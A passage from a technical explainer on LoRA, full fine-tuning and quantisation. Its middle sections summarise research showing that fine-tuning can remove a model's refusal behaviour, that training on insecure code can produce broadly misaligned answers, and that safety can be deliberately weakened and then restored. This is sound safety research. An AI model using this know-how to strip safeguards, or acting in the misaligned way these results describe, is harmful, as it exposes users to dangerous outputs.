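Whether a low-rank update matches full fine-tuning also depends on the task. Biderman and colleagues found that even low ranks could match full fine-tuning in chat quality when the training data was a broad mixture of instructions and conversations.

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also tests the hypothesis behind LoRA, that fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by an amount of low rank. On programming and mathematics, the changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. This may explain some of the gap between the two methods, but full fine-tuning may also use more directions than it needs, since rank 256 was enough to match it on the questions and answers.

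### A test designed to detect equality

If an experiment finds no significant difference between two methods, they may be equal, or the experiment may have been too noisy to tell them apart. Researchers can address this with an equivalence test, in which they set a margin in advance and count the methods as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, ran such a test on a 400-million-parameter model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained it on about 29,000 prompts, with 15 random seeds per method, and set the margin at two percentage points. At first they used conventional learning rates, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. The test was inconclusive because the 90% interval for the difference,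 1.2 to 3.0 points, included values both below and above the margin.

They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data and repeated the test with the best rate for each. LoRA now scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The interval for the difference ran from zero to 0.75 points in LoRA's favour, well inside the margin, so the methods counted as equivalent.

The tenfold rule would not have prevented the first result, because the two learning rates differed by a factor of ten both times. Both original rates were four times the best ones, which lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate search for each method rather than a conversion rule. This result covers only one small model and one dataset.

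Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning can also depend on what the model learns to write. Alderete and colleagues trained a text-generating model of the same size at the conventional learning rates. When it learned to write only "safe" or "unsafe", LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 2.65 points. When it also learned to write a one-sentence reason after the label, the methods tied at about 82.6%. The label comes before the reason, so the reason cannot influence it and the benefit must come from training. A fixed sentence of the same length brought no gain, and reasons taken from other prompts brought only part of the gain. Some of the improvement may make up for a poor learning rate, because halving LoRA's rate raised the label-only score by 1.7 points.

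### Making LoRA's steps resemble full fine-tuning

Another response to the gap is to change the optimiser. Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*, identify several ways in which a LoRA step differs from the step that full fine-tuning would take, and correct each one:

- LoRA changes A and B at the same time, which adds the unhelpful product of the two changes. LoFT updates them in turn.
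- Doubling A and halving B leaves their product unchanged but alters the next step. LoFT rescales the gradient so that only the product matters.
- Adam's running averages come from earlier steps, when A and B had different values. LoFT converts the averages to fit the current matrices.

At the highest rank the matrix allows, the method is identical to full fine-tuning with AdamW, a common version of Adam. At rank 16, the method raised the average score on common-sense questions from 73.6% to 76.1% on the original Llama 7B, and from 85.0% to 85.6% on Llama 3 8B.

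The only language model used in the direct comparison with full fine-tuning was GPT-2, an early and much smaller model. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 29.5 for full fine-tuning, 31.8 for LoFT and 34.8 for LoRA. On a larger version of GPT-2, the figures were 19.4, 19.3 and 19.8. All the methods used the same learning rate, so at least one of them was probably badly tuned. Training also seems to have failed in some of the LoRA runs on Llama. A lack of capacity cannot explain why LoRA scored 49.8% at rank 4 but 66.6% at rank 1.

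Lee and colleagues retested nine variants, including LoFT, and found that each one's advantage over plain LoRA shrank once they tuned the learning rate. At rank 16, LoFT also used 26% more memory than LoRA, and each training step took 3.2 times as long. A simplified version was almost as accurate as full LoFT, using 5% more memory than LoRA and taking 1.3 times as long per step. The case for changing the optimiser is therefore weak so far.

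### The same model outside the task

Fine-tuning on one subject can weaken a model's other skills, which researchers call forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured it by the average score on three benchmarks of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the average was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. After training on mathematics questions, the averages were much closer, at 55.9% with full fine-tuning and 56.7% with LoRA at rank 256.

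An adapter that learns less will also forget less, so a fair comparison is between models that have learned the task equally well. LoRA at rank 256 forgot less than full fine-tuning for the same HumanEval score on the programming questions, but full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting on the mathematics questions.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that LoRA's apparent advantage comes from comparing each method only at the learning rate that teaches the task best. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning learns slightly less but also forgets less. They plotted learning against forgetting for many rates and stages of training. On GPT-2, for every LoRA model they found a fully fine-tuned one that did at least as well on the task and forgot less, provided fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. They reproduced the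 2024 result when they kept only the best learning rate for each method. Full fine-tuning also did better on Llama-2-7B, but that test used mathematics questions, where Biderman and colleagues had already found it slightly better. LoRA's advantage on programming may therefore still hold in larger models.

### Intruder dimensions

Even when two models have the same task score, their weights may have changed in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues showed this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* with a standard technique, singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces. Each piece has a direction and a size, and the largest pieces have the most influence on the output. The researchers looked for new directions as follows:

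1. Split the original matrix and the fine-tuned matrix into their pieces.
2. Take the ten largest pieces of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compare the direction of each with every direction in the original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
4. If even the closest match falls below a chosen threshold, count the piece as an *intruder dimension*.

An intruder can lie within the space that the original directions cover. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction that mixes all 4,096 original ones equally has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each. It is new because the original matrix gave no special weight to that combination.

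The researchers examined Llama-2-7B models trained by Biderman and colleagues, and also RoBERTa, a small older model that they themselves trained to classify text. In the Llama models, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. A LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had no intruder dimensions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the largest one in each matrix, without retraining. In a Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 256, shrinking it to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking an original direction of similar size made forgetting worse. The experiment is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models. They cannot be the main cause of forgetting in general, because full fine-tuning usually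 causes more forgetting and produces almost no intruders.

LoRA's settings also affect the result. At a high learning rate, RoBERTa developed more intruders and forgot more under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. Keeping α at 8 also led to more intruders and more forgetting than setting it to twice the rank, although task accuracy was the same. Two LoRA models with equal task scores can therefore differ in general skills. Misbehaviour after fine-tuning can also differ.

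The harm builds up when a developer trains a model on one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well after the first task, but LoRA then lost performance on earlier tasks faster, especially at low ranks. Each task also added more intruder dimensions. The researchers recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them all.

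## How low-rank fine-tuning changes a model's safety behaviour

A rank-16 adapter on the example model trains 0.55% of the weights and leaves the rest frozen. Freezing the weights that safety training shaped does not guarantee that the model keeps its safety behaviour, because the running model adds a correction to each frozen matrix, and that correction can change every entry in the matrix. A small change may also be enough to undo a behaviour that depends on only a few of the weights.

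Refusal seems to depend more on a model's feed-forward weights than on its attention weights. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. The models were tested on 30 harmful AdvBench prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In one pair of models, copying all the feed-forward matrices made the second model refuse 27 prompts, while copying all the attention matrices made it refuse 10. In another pair, the counts were 17 and none. In all six searches that added feed-forward weights four layers at a time, starting with layers 8 to 11 helped most. Developers now usually put adapters on the feed-forward matrices, so adapters act on the weights that mattered most in this experiment. But the experiment tested whether copying weights transfers refusal,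 and fine-tuning experiments are needed to show whether training disturbs those weights.

### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave an early warning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They found that training on common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety behaviour, though less than training on harmful data did. By then, OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data, and Meta had released its Llama models openly.

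Later results with LoRA range from near-total loss of safety to improvement. In *Skin-Deep* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 30% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and with all of them after training on five harmless examples. Qwen-2.5-14B complied with none before training or after five examples, but with all of them after ten. By contrast, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless LoRA training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. In *CSULoRA* (2026), Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues found the effect of harmless data so inconsistent across datasets and settings that they added unsafe examples to produce an effect they could study.

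One reason for the spread may be that safety does not decline in proportion to how far the weights move. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and used the change in its weights to define a "danger" direction. They defined a "safety" direction in the same way, by running DPO on safety preferences. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far its weights moved along each direction. Movement towards danger grew throughout, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. A safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the movement, then dropped below 1 even though the weights were now moving more slowly. Two runs that differ slightly in length or learning rate could therefore end with very different safety scores.

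It is less clear that the harmless data pushed the model towards danger specifically. Wang and colleagues obtained the safety direction by DPO, but they used supervised fine-tuning for both the danger direction and the harmless run. Some of the overlap may therefore come from what any supervised training on answers teaches, such as always answering. They do show that moving the weights along the danger direction makes the model less safe. They also used LoRA to score how risky each training example is, and these scores carried over to full fine-tuning, which suggests that similar examples reduce safety under both methods.

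### Measuring safety together with capability

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose their training settings. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that safety studies often pick them arbitrarily, whereas a developer would keep whichever version of the model did the task best. They used LoRA to fine-tune four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets, four of which have answers that a program can check. After each of five passes over the data, they measured task accuracy and the share of harmful answers to 1,840 unsafe questions.

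Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and rarer again later, while accuracy kept rising, so the last version was usually the most accurate and the one a developer would deploy. By then, both 8-billion-parameter models were on average about as safe as before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen was safer, and only the 1-billion-parameter Llama was clearly less safe. For example, fine-tuning the larger Llama on school mathematics raised its accuracy from 46% to 68% and its share of harmful answers from 5.1% to 6.9%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers.

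The runs in *Skin-Deep* stopped at 200 examples, which would be early in a first pass over any of these datasets, so the results may reflect a stage that longer training goes through. This cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, because a jump to 100% compliance is far larger than anything Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw, and the studies also used different prompts and judges.

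Measured safety depends heavily on the choice of judge. Training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, taught models to answer with a single letter, even when the question was about something dangerous. The judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these letters unsafe, so the most accurate 4-billion-parameter Qwen appeared to give harmful answers to 49% of unsafe questions, up from 27%. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the judge scored this as a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking the perplexity of the answers, since a high value is a sign of incoherent text.

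Even when a model's answers are coherent, whether fine-tuning appears to have made it safer can depend on the benchmark. After mathematics training, the larger Llama was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. With the smallest Llama, harmful answers often became rarer while compliance became more common, which is possible because a model can respond to a dangerous request with harmless general information. Showing that fine-tuning "broke" a model's safety requires at least a task score, a check that the model still writes sensibly, and more than one benchmark.

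### A case where low rank made misbehaviour spread

None of these experiments shows whether full fine-tuning would have done less damage than LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt compared the two methods on emergent misalignment, using Qwen2.5-32B and the 6,000 examples of insecure code from the original work. They started both methods from the same weights and trained on the same data for 750 steps. The LoRA adapters had rank 32 and covered all the weight matrices in each layer. Across four random seeds and 3,200 answers per method, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

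Drake and Eberstadt first compared LoRA and full fine-tuning at learning rates that differed by a factor of two. They then trained LoRA once more at the rate they had used for full fine-tuning, with the same software and type of processor. LoRA still produced 3.5% misaligned answers, compared with 0.1% in an existing full fine-tuning run. Models trained on code also often reply in code, which could hide misbehaviour from a test designed for prose. But when only coherent prose was counted, full fine-tuning never exceeded 1.6% misaligned answers under any of four training recipes. It still produced some, with 7 in 800 under one recipe, compared with 1 for a model trained on secure code.

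Among LoRA models too, those with fewer trained weights misbehaved more. The misalignment rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, in single runs. Higher-rank models also tended to write more insecure code, so they had learned the narrow task better while misbehaving less elsewhere. The cause may not be rank alone, because every rank-64 adapter also fitted the training data more closely than every rank-1 adapter.

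Full fine-tuning gave no such protection when the training data was openly harmful. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same model on bad medical advice, with good advice as a control:

| Fine-tuning data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Each medical figure comes from one run, but the gap between bad and good advice is too large to be noise. Explicit harmfulness alone does not explain the pattern. Under full fine-tuning, risky financial advice produced 13.9% misaligned answers and extreme sports advice 6.4%, although an independent rating found both more explicitly harmful than the medical advice.

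### The persona explanation and its tests

Drake and Eberstadt explain the result by a general "persona" that the model has before fine-tuning. The model can get better at predicting insecure code by learning the specific habit of writing flawed code, or by strengthening a general tendency to behave badly, which makes flawed code somewhat more likely. Strengthening the general tendency takes less change because it already exists, so LoRA, which has less capacity for change, does that and the misbehaviour spreads beyond code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the specific habit instead. Bad medical advice is so close to general misbehaviour that training on it with either method makes the model misbehave more broadly.

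LoRA's limited "capacity" here must be a limited ability to find the specific solution within 750 steps, rather than a lack of storage. At the estimated two bits per weight, even a rank-1 adapter on the smaller example model can store 5.5 million bits, or about 900 bits for each of the 6,000 examples. That is probably enough for a short piece of code, and a rank-32 adapter on a 32-billion-parameter model can store far more. Drake and Eberstadt use "capacity" to mean a combination of rank and how far training has gone.

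To test the account, they needed to locate the persona. They averaged the model's internal activations over misaligned answers, did the same for aligned answers, and took the difference between the two averages as its direction. They then intervened on it in several ways:

- They added the direction to models that shared only pretraining with its source. This produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size.
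- They removed the direction from a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, using the direction found in that same model. Misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing.
- They blocked the direction during LoRA training on insecure code and unblocked it for the test. Among prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction.
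- They presented the insecure code during training as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for, a technique called inoculation. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to none in 800.

Together, these results are good evidence that the direction has a causal role. The inoculation result is a little harder to interpret because the share of insecure code also fell, from 28% to 10%, so the model had learned less of the insecure coding itself.

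Moving the model's activations along the persona direction tests the shortcut directly. Before training, this lowered the loss on insecure code, while moving them in a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, moving them along the persona direction hardly changed the loss, as expected if the model no longer needed the shift. However, the initial effect was only moderately stronger for insecure code than for secure code (slopes of −0.52 and −0.37), so the shortcut is not very specific to insecure code.

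Blocking the persona direction does not always work. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 19% to 28%. They suggest that training compensated for the push. They also used another group's method to build a second persona direction without using any misaligned model. Adding this direction to a model also caused misalignment, but LoRA's weight changes did not concentrate on it, and removing it from the medical model did not help. The term "persona" may therefore cover several related directions.

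We do not know how far the comparison between methods generalises. LoRA failed to produce the effect in one of five seeds, and it produced no clear effect at any rank in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-27B the LoRA result was borderline, at 1.7% compared with 0.5% for the control. Fine-tuning on insecure code also misaligns GPT-4o, but the published work does not report whether it changed all the weights. The 3.4% rate is also low enough for errors by the judge to matter. The experiment shows that training fewer weights is not necessarily safer, but it does not establish that LoRA is generally the more dangerous method.

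### Weakening safety and then restoring it

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may not know what it learned, and may want to train its safety behaviour back in. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened the safety behaviour of four open models with six fine-tuning methods, then tested how well the same methods restored it. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral, GLM and Gemma families. Four of the methods train the model to imitate example answers: LoRA, QLoRA (LoRA on a model stored in 4 bits), AdaLoRA and IA3, which only rescales the model's internal activations. The other two, DPO and its relative ORPO, train the model on preference pairs, and ORPO also trains it to imitate the preferred answer.

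Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 1,900 unsafe questions and scored the answers by majority vote of three judge models. ORPO weakened safety the most. LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and DPO had smaller, similar effects, and IA3 had little effect. QLoRA stores the frozen weights in 4 bits, which made no obvious difference compared with LoRA. LoRA needed the least data to weaken safety. Gemma resisted every method except ORPO, so the original model mattered as much as the method.

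A model whose safety has been weakened may still score well on ordinary benchmarks. Average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning was 74.7% beforehand and stayed between 73.6% and 75.7% with four of the six methods. It fell to 68.5% with LoRA and 69.9% with QLoRA, partly because the models became worse at following instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tried to restore safety in only two of the models, Llama and Gemma. DPO did best overall, but not on models that LoRA or QLoRA had weakened. They attribute its overall result to the many kinds of acceptable answers in safety datasets. Methods based on imitation tend to copy the wording of those answers, while DPO learns only which answer of a pair is safer, and this carries over better to new questions. DPO also reduced capability the most, though the drop was notable on Llama and small on Gemma.

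Restoration sometimes made models less safe. Gemma models that the earlier attack had failed to weaken gave more unsafe answers after they were repaired with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO. Zhang and colleagues also put Llama through five rounds of weakening and restoring, using ORPO for both. Capability declined modestly, and each restoration tended to leave the model less safe than the previous one had. Developers should therefore test whether a model needs repair before repairing it, and keep a clean copy.

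None of the four imitation methods that Zhang and colleagues ranked trains all the weights, and they left out RLHF because of its cost. Their ranking can help in choosing among cheap methods, but it doesn't show whether any of them matches full fine-tuning or RLHF.

### Constraining the update

It would be better to prevent the damage. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a correction that needs no extra data or training. It relies on the fact that developers often release both a base model and its aligned version, the one that has been through post-training:

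1. For each weight matrix, subtract the base weights from the aligned weights. The difference shows how post-training moved the matrix.
2. Project the adapter's update onto the directions of that difference, which keeps only the part that lies along them.
3. Compare the projected update with the original. If their similarity is below a threshold, use the projected version in that layer; otherwise leave the update alone.

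In two dimensions, suppose post-training moved the weights along (1, 0) and an adapter adds (5, 12). The projection of the adapter's update onto the post-training direction is (5, 0), and the cosine similarity between the projection and the full update is 5/13, or 0.38. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the method keeps only the projection. An update of (12, 5) has a similarity of 0.92, so the method keeps all of it.

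Marchenko Breneur and colleagues object that this all-or-nothing choice can discard what the adapter learned about its task. CSULoRA instead shrinks the part of the update outside the aligned directions, and shrinks it more when it makes up most of the update. Under a simplified version of the formula, (5, 12) becomes about (5, 2.3), while (12, 5) becomes (12, 4.3). The full method does this to the input and output sides of each matrix, then rewrites the result as an adapter of the original rank.

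They tested both methods on two small models after LoRA training on instructions that included a small share of unsafe examples. They also tested SaLoRA, which adds a fixed module to preserve the model's internal activations on safety prompts. Each cell shows accuracy at following instructions, followed by the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
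|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6% / 2.7% | 76.5% / 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% / 60.6% | 84.4% / 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9% / 62.1% | 85.1% / 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% / 40.6% | 85.0% / 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% / 1.7% | 85.8% / 1.4% |

CSULoRA restored refusal on both models and lost some of the task gain only on Llama. SafeLoRA worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama, although Hsu and colleagues had reported that it kept a model about as safe as the original even after training on purely malicious data. The comparison used one random seed and default settings for the rival methods, and it detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which cannot distinguish harmful answers from useless ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* likewise finds that SaLoRA helps little against contaminated data, cutting the attack success rate only from about 95% to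 between 84% and 88%.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on harmless data. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on mathematics, it roughly halved the rate of harmful answers, from 6.9% to 3.2%, and barely changed accuracy. On science questions, it lowered the smallest Llama's accuracy by 8 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen became less accurate on the science questions and less safe, with harmful answers rising from 5.7% to 9.7%. The method therefore needs to be tested separately for each model and task.

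These uneven results may come from the method's assumption that the difference between aligned and base weights represents safety. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and use a chat format, so the difference includes those changes too. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their aligned directions are only a proxy and may be incomplete or mixed with other things the model learned.

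Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned each model once on mathematics and once on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main aligned directions. This part improved mathematics more in the first case, and increased harmfulness more in the second, than an equally large part along random directions. In a second experiment, they trained on a mixture of both kinds of data and removed the part along the aligned directions. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random parts, and mathematical performance fell more. They conclude that any change to the weights along the aligned directions has a large effect, good or bad.

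Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, argue the opposite, that a small set of safety directions exists apart from general ability. They use a different method to find these directions, based on the model's activations when it refuses harmful requests. They then add a safety correction within those directions to the fine-tuned weights. After LoRA training on sorting news articles into topics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama refused only 4% of AdvBench prompts. With the correction it refused all of them, and its sorting accuracy fell only from 86% to 85%. But a model trained to name topics may answer a dangerous request with a topic, which is harmless but not a refusal, so the 4% refusal rate may overstate the damage to safety.

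The two views are not strictly incompatible, because Ponkshe and colleagues tested directions taken from weight differences, while Zhou and colleagues took theirs from refusals. CSULoRA's strong results could come from picking out unsafe changes or simply from shrinking the adapter. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not compare it with an adapter shrunk by the same amount in random directions.

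## How quantisation works and what it costs in capability

Quantisation shrinks the example model's 16 GB of frozen weights, which LoRA leaves unchanged, by rounding them. The rounding puts a small error in almost every weight, and how well the model still works depends on how large those errors are and where in the model they occur.

### Rounding to a grid

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In the simplest scheme, these stand for the whole numbers from −8 to 7, multiplied by a step size, or scale. The program takes a block of weights and picks a step that lets the largest weight fit in this range. It then divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and stores the whole numbers along with the step. Multiplying each whole number by the step gives the approximate weight.

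For example, a block might contain the weights 0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and −0.04. A step of 0.1 puts the largest at 7, the top of the range. The stored numbers are 1, −3, 7 and 0, which represent 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.05.

If the 0.70 were 7.0 instead, the step would have to grow to 1.0, and the other three weights in the block would all round to zero. An outlier like this doesn't affect other blocks, because each block has its own step, so smaller blocks limit the damage. But each block also has to store a scale, so using smaller blocks means storing more scales.

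Each extra bit roughly halves the step between levels, which cuts the average squared error to about a quarter (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). Many formats also store an offset for each block. If all the weights in a block lie between 0.2 and 0.9, an offset lets the 16 levels cover just that range instead of including negative numbers.

### Bits per weight, memory and speed

The scales and offsets add to the size of the model. A block of 64 four-bit weights with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset takes 64 × 4 + 16 + 16 = 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. A block of 32 takes 5 bits per weight, because the same overhead is spread over half as many weights.

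Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured the effect of the extra half bit by testing how well each quantised model predicted the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. With blocks of 64, perplexity rose by about 15% for Qwen2.5-3B and 4% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 11% and 3% with blocks of 32.

For the example model, the size in gigabytes equals the bits per weight, because 8 billion weights of 8 bits take up 8 GB. Dividing memory bandwidth by size gives a ceiling on speed for one user. A high-end consumer graphics card reads about 1 TB per second:

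| Storage | Bits per weight | Size | Ceiling at 1 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 16 GB | 62 tokens per second |
| 8-bit, blocks of 64 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB | 118 tokens per second |
| 4-bit, blocks of 64 | 4.5 | 4.5 GB | 222 tokens per second |

The speed-up comes entirely from reading less data from memory. The processor usually converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so it does as much arithmetic as before, plus the conversion. The speed-up disappears once arithmetic is the bottleneck.

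Suppose the card does 100 trillion operations per second. The example model needs 16 billion operations per token, which take 0.16 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 16 milliseconds at 16 bits and 4.5 milliseconds at 4 bits, so with one user the 4-bit model is 3.6 times as fast. With 28 users in a batch, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the 4-bit weights, and beyond that the advantage shrinks. At 100 users, the arithmetic takes 16 milliseconds and the two versions run at the same speed.

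A long prompt has the same effect as a large batch, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. Kurt timed Llama-3.1-8B in 13 quantised formats of 3 to 8 bits on a server without a graphics card. All 13 generated text faster than the 16-bit original, which produced 2.8 tokens per second. The fastest, a 3-bit format, produced 9.9. But only three processed a 512-token prompt faster than the original, and the slowest took 1.7 times as long.

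Generation speed did not follow file size closely either. One popular 4-bit format was 3.3 times smaller than the original but only 1.8 times as fast, about the same speed as the 8-bit format. The reduction in file size is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the speedup, which good software can approach.

### What GPTQ and AWQ add

Plain rounding treats every weight alike, but an error in a weight affects a layer's output more when that weight multiplies large inputs, and errors in two weights can cancel out. GPTQ and AWQ both run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model and use the recorded inputs to round the weights in a way that changes each layer's output less. Both can use the same file format as plain rounding, so the resulting model need not be larger or slower than a plainly rounded one.

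GPTQ makes errors cancel. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, set the goal of keeping each layer's output, rather than its weights, as close as possible to the original. For each weight matrix, the method works as follows:

1. Record the inputs that the matrix receives on the calibration text, and compute how strongly each input varies together with every other.
2. Round the first column of weights, all of which multiply the same input.
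3. Compute the error this causes in the output, and adjust all the columns not yet rounded to compensate for it.
4. Round the next column, including its adjustment, and continue to the last.

If an output depends on two weights, 0.34 and 0.24, whose inputs are always equal, only the sum of the weights, 0.58, affects the output. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. GPTQ rounds 0.34 to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second weight, which becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.3. The sum is now 0.6, so the error falls from 0.08 to 0.02, even though the second weight ends up further from its original value than with plain rounding.

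An earlier method used the same kind of compensation but chose a separate rounding order for each row of the matrix, so it had to repeat the most compute-intensive calculation for every weight. Frantar and colleagues found that the order hardly matters in large layers. GPTQ therefore uses one order for all rows and does the calculation once per column, which is about 4,000 times less often for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. This let it quantise a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one GPU. The compressed model generated text 3.25 times as fast as the original on one type of GPU and 4.5 times as fast on a cheaper type.

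AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) protects the weights that matter most. Its developers found that keeping just 1% of the weights accurate greatly reduces the error, and that the size of the inputs identifies these weights better than the size of the weights themselves. Storing 1% of a matrix in a different format would be awkward for the hardware, so AWQ rescales instead:

1. Record the typical size of each input on the calibration text.
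2. Multiply the weights that meet large inputs by a factor above 1, and divide those inputs by the same factor. The output stays the same.
3. Round the rescaled weights.
4. Try different strengths of rescaling and keep the one with the smallest output error.

A weight of 0.24 with an input of 10 contributes 2.4 to the output. Rounded to 0.2, it contributes 2.0. If AWQ doubles the weight to 0.48 and halves the input to 5, the weight rounds to 0.5 and contributes 2.5, so the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the factor is too large, the rescaled weight can become the largest in its block, which makes the rounding step larger for the other weights. Step 4 therefore searches for a suitable factor.

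Neither AWQ nor GPTQ reliably beats plain rounding. In Kaya's comparison at 4.5 bits, AWQ roughly halved the rise in perplexity for Qwen2.5-3B, from 15% to 8%, but helped Llama-3.2-3B only slightly. GPTQ did marginally worse than plain rounding on Llama and produced a broken model on Qwen. Kaya tested only one software package and two small models. A small output error on calibration text is also a poor guide to refusal. Kadadekar found that refusal had fallen sharply in several AWQ and GPTQ models whose quality scores were stable.

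### GGUF and its k-quants

People who run models on their own computers mostly use GGUF files, the format of the free program llama.cpp. In a name such as Q4_K_M, "4" is the nominal number of bits per weight, "K" is the family and "M" is the size variant (small, medium or large).

The older GGUF formats use blocks of 32 weights with a 16-bit scale, and some add a 16-bit offset. At 4 bits, this comes to 4.5 bits per weight without the offset and 5 with it. The newer 4-bit k-quant format includes both a scale and an offset but still uses only 4.5 bits per weight, because it quantises them too. It groups eight blocks of 32 into a super-block of 256 weights. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and two 16-bit numbers for the whole super-block convert these into real values. The total is 1,024 bits for the weights, 96 for the block scales and offsets, and 32 for the two super-block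 numbers, or 1,152 bits for 256 weights.

A complete file usually uses more bits per weight than the nominal figure, because llama.cpp gives some matrices more bits than others. Kurt's Q4_K_M file was 69.4% smaller than the 16-bit original, which works out at 4.9 bits per weight. At that rate, the example model would take 4.9 GB. A comparison of two "4-bit" formats may therefore be a comparison of 4.25 bits with 5.

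llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, which introduced k-quants, reports that larger models were almost proportionally slower on an ordinary desktop processor. Compared with the 4-bit model, the 5-bit model was 22% larger and about 20% slower, and the 6-bit model was 44% larger and about 40% slower. On an ARM processor, where memory was less of a bottleneck, the 3-bit arithmetic was 22% slower than the 4-bit arithmetic, even though the 3-bit model was smaller.

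### MXFP4 and NVFP4

The newest data-centre processors can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, which speeds up arithmetic as well as reducing memory traffic. They do so in particular formats, such as MXFP4, an open industry standard that recent NVIDIA and AMD processors support, and NVIDIA's own NVFP4.

Both replace the evenly spaced grid with a tiny floating-point number: one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. The possible sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. (NF4, the format used in QLoRA, also spaces its levels unevenly.)

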